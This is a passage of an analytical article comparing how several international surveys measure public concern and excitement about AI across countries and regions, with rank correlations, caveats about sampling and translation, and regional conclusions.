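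| Country | Pew | Ipsos | Pew rank | Ipsos rank | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 64% | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Australia | 49% | 67% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Britain | 39% | 62% | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Indonesia | 32% | 43% | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Japan | 28% | 31% | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| India | 19% | 63% | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| South Korea | 16% | 40% | 7 | 6 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 18. For n countries the formula is

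rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / [n × (n² − 1)]

which gives 1 − 108 / 336 = 0.68. That is fairly high, but with seven countries a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. India causes half of the disagreement. Without it the correlation is 0.89.

These seven countries make the agreement between the surveys look stronger than it is, since three are English-speaking and four are Asian. Brazil and Italy are among the five most concerned countries in Pew's survey, at 48% and 50%, but both are below the 32-country average of 50% for nervousness in Ipsos' survey. Adding them would lower the correlation to between 0.06 and 0.56, depending on how far below 50% they are. The two surveys agree well about the English-speaking countries and East Asia, but much less about the rest.

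Several things could explain why Brazil and Italy differ from the others. Pew's "more concerned" group includes people who are mildly uneasy but not at all excited. This may fit Italy, where 12% were more excited than concerned. Translation may also matter, because the obvious Italian word for "nervous", *nervoso*, often means irritable.

Survey coverage is a better explanation for Brazil. Only 10% of Brazilians told Pew they were more excited than concerned, which is hard to reconcile with the enthusiasm Ipsos reports for Latin America. Ipsos describes its Brazilian sample as more "connected" than the population. Poushter and colleagues found that concern is more common among people with less education in about half of the countries they surveyed, and among less frequent internet users in many. A survey of well-connected Brazilians would therefore probably understate the country's concern.

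### Good or bad for humanity?

The World Values Survey offers a third view because it reaches people offline and asks for a judgment about humanity. Flanders and Nungsari sorted its 24 countries into three groups by people's values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The first group is Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, which are religious and have fewer economic and educational resources. The second has ten countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Pakistan, Peru and South Africa. The third has ten countries that are more secular and mostly rich, including Canada, Greece, Japan, Sweden and the United States.

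| Group | AI is good, among those who judged | Had not heard of AI | Good, counting them | Bad, counting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious, fewer resources | 65.7% | 17.5% | 54% | 28% |
| Mixed | 57.3% | 13.0% | 50% | 37% |
| Secular, mostly rich | 61.0% | 5.8% | 57% | 37% |

The last two columns are rough calculations from the first two and leave out people who answered "don't know". The religious group has the highest share of favourable answers among people with a view. When people who have never heard of AI are included, the mostly rich group has the highest share calling AI good, and about the same share calling it bad as the mixed group. No version of these figures shows a steady trend in opinion from poorer to richer countries.

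They also conflict with the 2021 World Risk Poll, in which more people in Northern Africa expected AI to harm their country than to help it. A few years later, Egypt and Morocco were in the most favourable of these three groups, although the group's average may not apply to each country. The two surveys also asked different questions, and opinions could have changed in between.

Flanders and Nungsari caution that their checks do not establish that the translations are equivalent. The groups differ by at most 9 points, so translations that made AI sound slightly better in a few languages could change the groups' order.

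### What might explain the differences

A correlation has to exceed about 0.40 to be statistically significant with 25 countries, or 0.36 with 30. Those thresholds assume that countries are independent cases, but Canada and the United States, for example, share a language, news and most of their AI products. Testing ten unrelated causes gives a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

In the Pew data, concern about AI correlates most strongly with trust in government. Across the 25 countries, the share of people who trust their own country to regulate AI has a correlation of −0.51 with the share who are more concerned than excited, so concern tends to be lower where trust is higher.

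| Correlation with "more concerned" | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in own country to regulate AI | −0.51 | −0.75 to −0.15 |
| Same, without India and Greece | −0.35 | −0.67 to 0.07 |
| Share who have heard a lot about AI | 0.36 | −0.04 to 0.66 |

Much of that relationship comes from India, where 89% trust their country to regulate AI and 19% are more concerned, and Greece, where 22% trust it and 47% are more concerned. Trust also doesn't explain the countries that stand out most. Australians and Canadians are concerned even though about 65% trust their country to regulate AI, while the Japanese are not very concerned even though only 41% do. The causation could also run the other way, because people who like AI may be more willing to believe that a government can manage it. Low trust may well contribute to concern in Greece, Italy and Brazil, but it doesn't explain concern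 across countries in general.

The last row of the table shows why country averages are a poor guide to individual attitudes. People in richer countries have heard more about AI (Poushter and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 with GDP per person), and countries where people have heard more tend to have slightly higher levels of concern. But inside a single country the pattern is often the opposite, with excitement outweighing concern more often among the well-informed than among everyone else. The country averages therefore don't show that keeping people uninformed would reduce worry. The correlation of 0.36 also drops to 0.23 when people who gave no answer about their feelings are excluded.

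Democracy is the most thoroughly tested possible explanation. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) compares acceptance of AI in the 47 countries in the Melbourne–KPMG data with an index that scores democracy from 0 to 10. People in more democratic countries tend to accept AI less, and the index alone accounts for 48.5% of the variation in acceptance (a correlation of −0.70). Adding the index to a model reduces the difference between emerging and advanced economies by 35% to 40%. After also controlling for age, sex, education, income and AI literacy, the remaining difference is small or insignificant.

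In that full model, a country 5 points higher on the democracy index scores only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on scales from 1 to 7, and the effect on trust in AI is no longer significant. The result for acceptance holds without China, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and with democracy scores from 2017. It therefore doesn't seem to be caused by a few autocracies or by AI's recent effect on politics. Kiss and Rosa-García suggest that people used to opaque decisions by the state may be less bothered by opaque AI. A simpler possibility is that people in less free countries are more careful about criticising what their governments promote.

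The full model, including controls, uses 11 variables to explain differences among 47 countries. Eleven random variables would be expected to explain about 24% of that variation. One control is people's own rating of how well they can use AI. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with survey statements, would raise both that rating and trust in AI, so the model may partly be explaining that tendency. Kiss and Rosa-García warn that their results are correlations, that having only 47 countries limits how many controls they can use, and that online panels may select different people in different countries. The results also concern acceptance of AI, and people can accept AI while still worrying about it.

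Economic expectations may not explain why some countries are more worried about AI than others. Ipsos found in 2025 that people in the countries most excited about AI, such as Thailand, Indonesia and Malaysia, were also the most likely to think it would benefit their economies. But the same respondents answered both questions, and expecting AI to bring prosperity is close to being excited about it. Forecasts of economic growth would be a better test, because respondents can't influence them. Japan casts doubt on an explanation based on growth, because its economy has grown slowly for decades and its people are among the least worried. Expected benefits are also a poor guide to fear, since Thais are both unusually excited and unusually nervous.

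A person's optimism about science strongly predicts their opinion of AI. In the mostly rich group of World Values Survey countries, people one standard deviation more optimistic about science were about 14 percentage points more likely to call AI good. The difference was 8 points in the mixed group, and slightly negative but too imprecise to interpret in the religious group. But the religious group was the least optimistic about science and had the most favourable view of AI, so optimism about science can't explain why it differs from the other groups. Flanders and Nungsari also trained models on 23 countries at a time to predict individual opinions in the remaining one. The models did barely better than guessing in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco.

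An earlier study, Rice and Wu's *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, used a different Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies. The share who considered AI good for society ranged from 43% to 85% across those economies. Rice and Wu examined factors including religiousness, trust in institutions and support for science. Flanders and Nungsari describe the effects among individuals as mostly small, which leaves much of the variation between economies unexplained.

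Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that religion helps explain why Americans are less optimistic than Europeans. In 2021, 25% of religious Americans and 43% of other Americans expected AI to mostly help. Religion was important to 58% of Americans, compared with 31% of people in Northern and Western Europe. If only 31% of Americans were religious and nothing else changed, 37% would expect AI to mostly help (0.31 × 25 + 0.69 × 43), compared with the actual 32%. The figure for Northern and Western Europe was 48%, so religion would account for about 5 points of the 16-point gap. This explanation fits other countries less well, as the World Values Survey's most favourable group is also its most religious.

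The foundation also points out that people in countries leading in AI development, such as China, Japan and South Korea, were optimistic. People in the United States were not, even though the country leads the world in private investment in AI.

### A verdict for each group of countries

East Asians are less worried about AI than most people, and this is the best-supported regional finding. Both waves of the World Risk Poll found it, as did Pew's survey in Japan and South Korea and Ipsos's survey in Japan, South Korea and China. Questionable translations or a habit of choosing middle answers could explain part of the result, but they are unlikely to explain why surveys with such different questions all found it.

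People in rich English-speaking countries are now more worried about AI than most. Pew and Ipsos both found this, and Ipsos used online panels in nearly every country, so survey mode alone doesn't explain Pew's result. The evidence is weaker for Britain, which is only 5 points above the median in Pew's survey. The contrast may be recent. In 2021, 26% of people in Australia and New Zealand expected AI to mostly harm their country, slightly below the world average.

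Concern about AI varies within continental Europe. In Pew's survey, Greece and Italy are close to the United States, while Germany and Sweden are close to Japan. YouGov's contrast between English-speaking countries and Western Europe is therefore plausible for the northern part of the continent. The contrast doesn't extend to fears of extinction, since between 9% and 16% of respondents chose AI as a likely cause in every Western country YouGov surveyed.

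Latin America's reputation for optimism about AI comes mostly from online samples. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, it had the highest share of people expecting harm of any region. In 2025, Argentina, Brazil and Mexico were all at or above Pew's median for concern and below its median for excitement. The four Latin American countries in the World Values Survey are in its least favourable group. Ipsos may well be right that the people it reaches online are optimistic, but that finding shouldn't be applied to whole populations.

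Southeast Asians are unusually excited about AI, at least online, but not clearly less worried. Nervousness is above average in Thailand and below average in Indonesia. Pew found that 32% of Indonesians were more concerned than excited, close to the median of 34% across the countries surveyed.

It is unclear whether people in India are more or less worried about AI than people elsewhere. India ranks among the most nervous countries in Ipsos' survey but is the second least concerned in Pew's, where a quarter of respondents gave no answer.

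Results for sub-Saharan Africa are also inconsistent. In the World Risk Poll, the region was less pessimistic than Europe in 2019 but more pessimistic in 2021. In Pew's 2025 survey, the three African countries included were slightly less concerned than the median. Some of these differences may reflect how each questionnaire described AI to people who had never heard of it. No large survey since 2021 has covered enough of the world's poorest countries to show whether people there worry more or less than people elsewhere.
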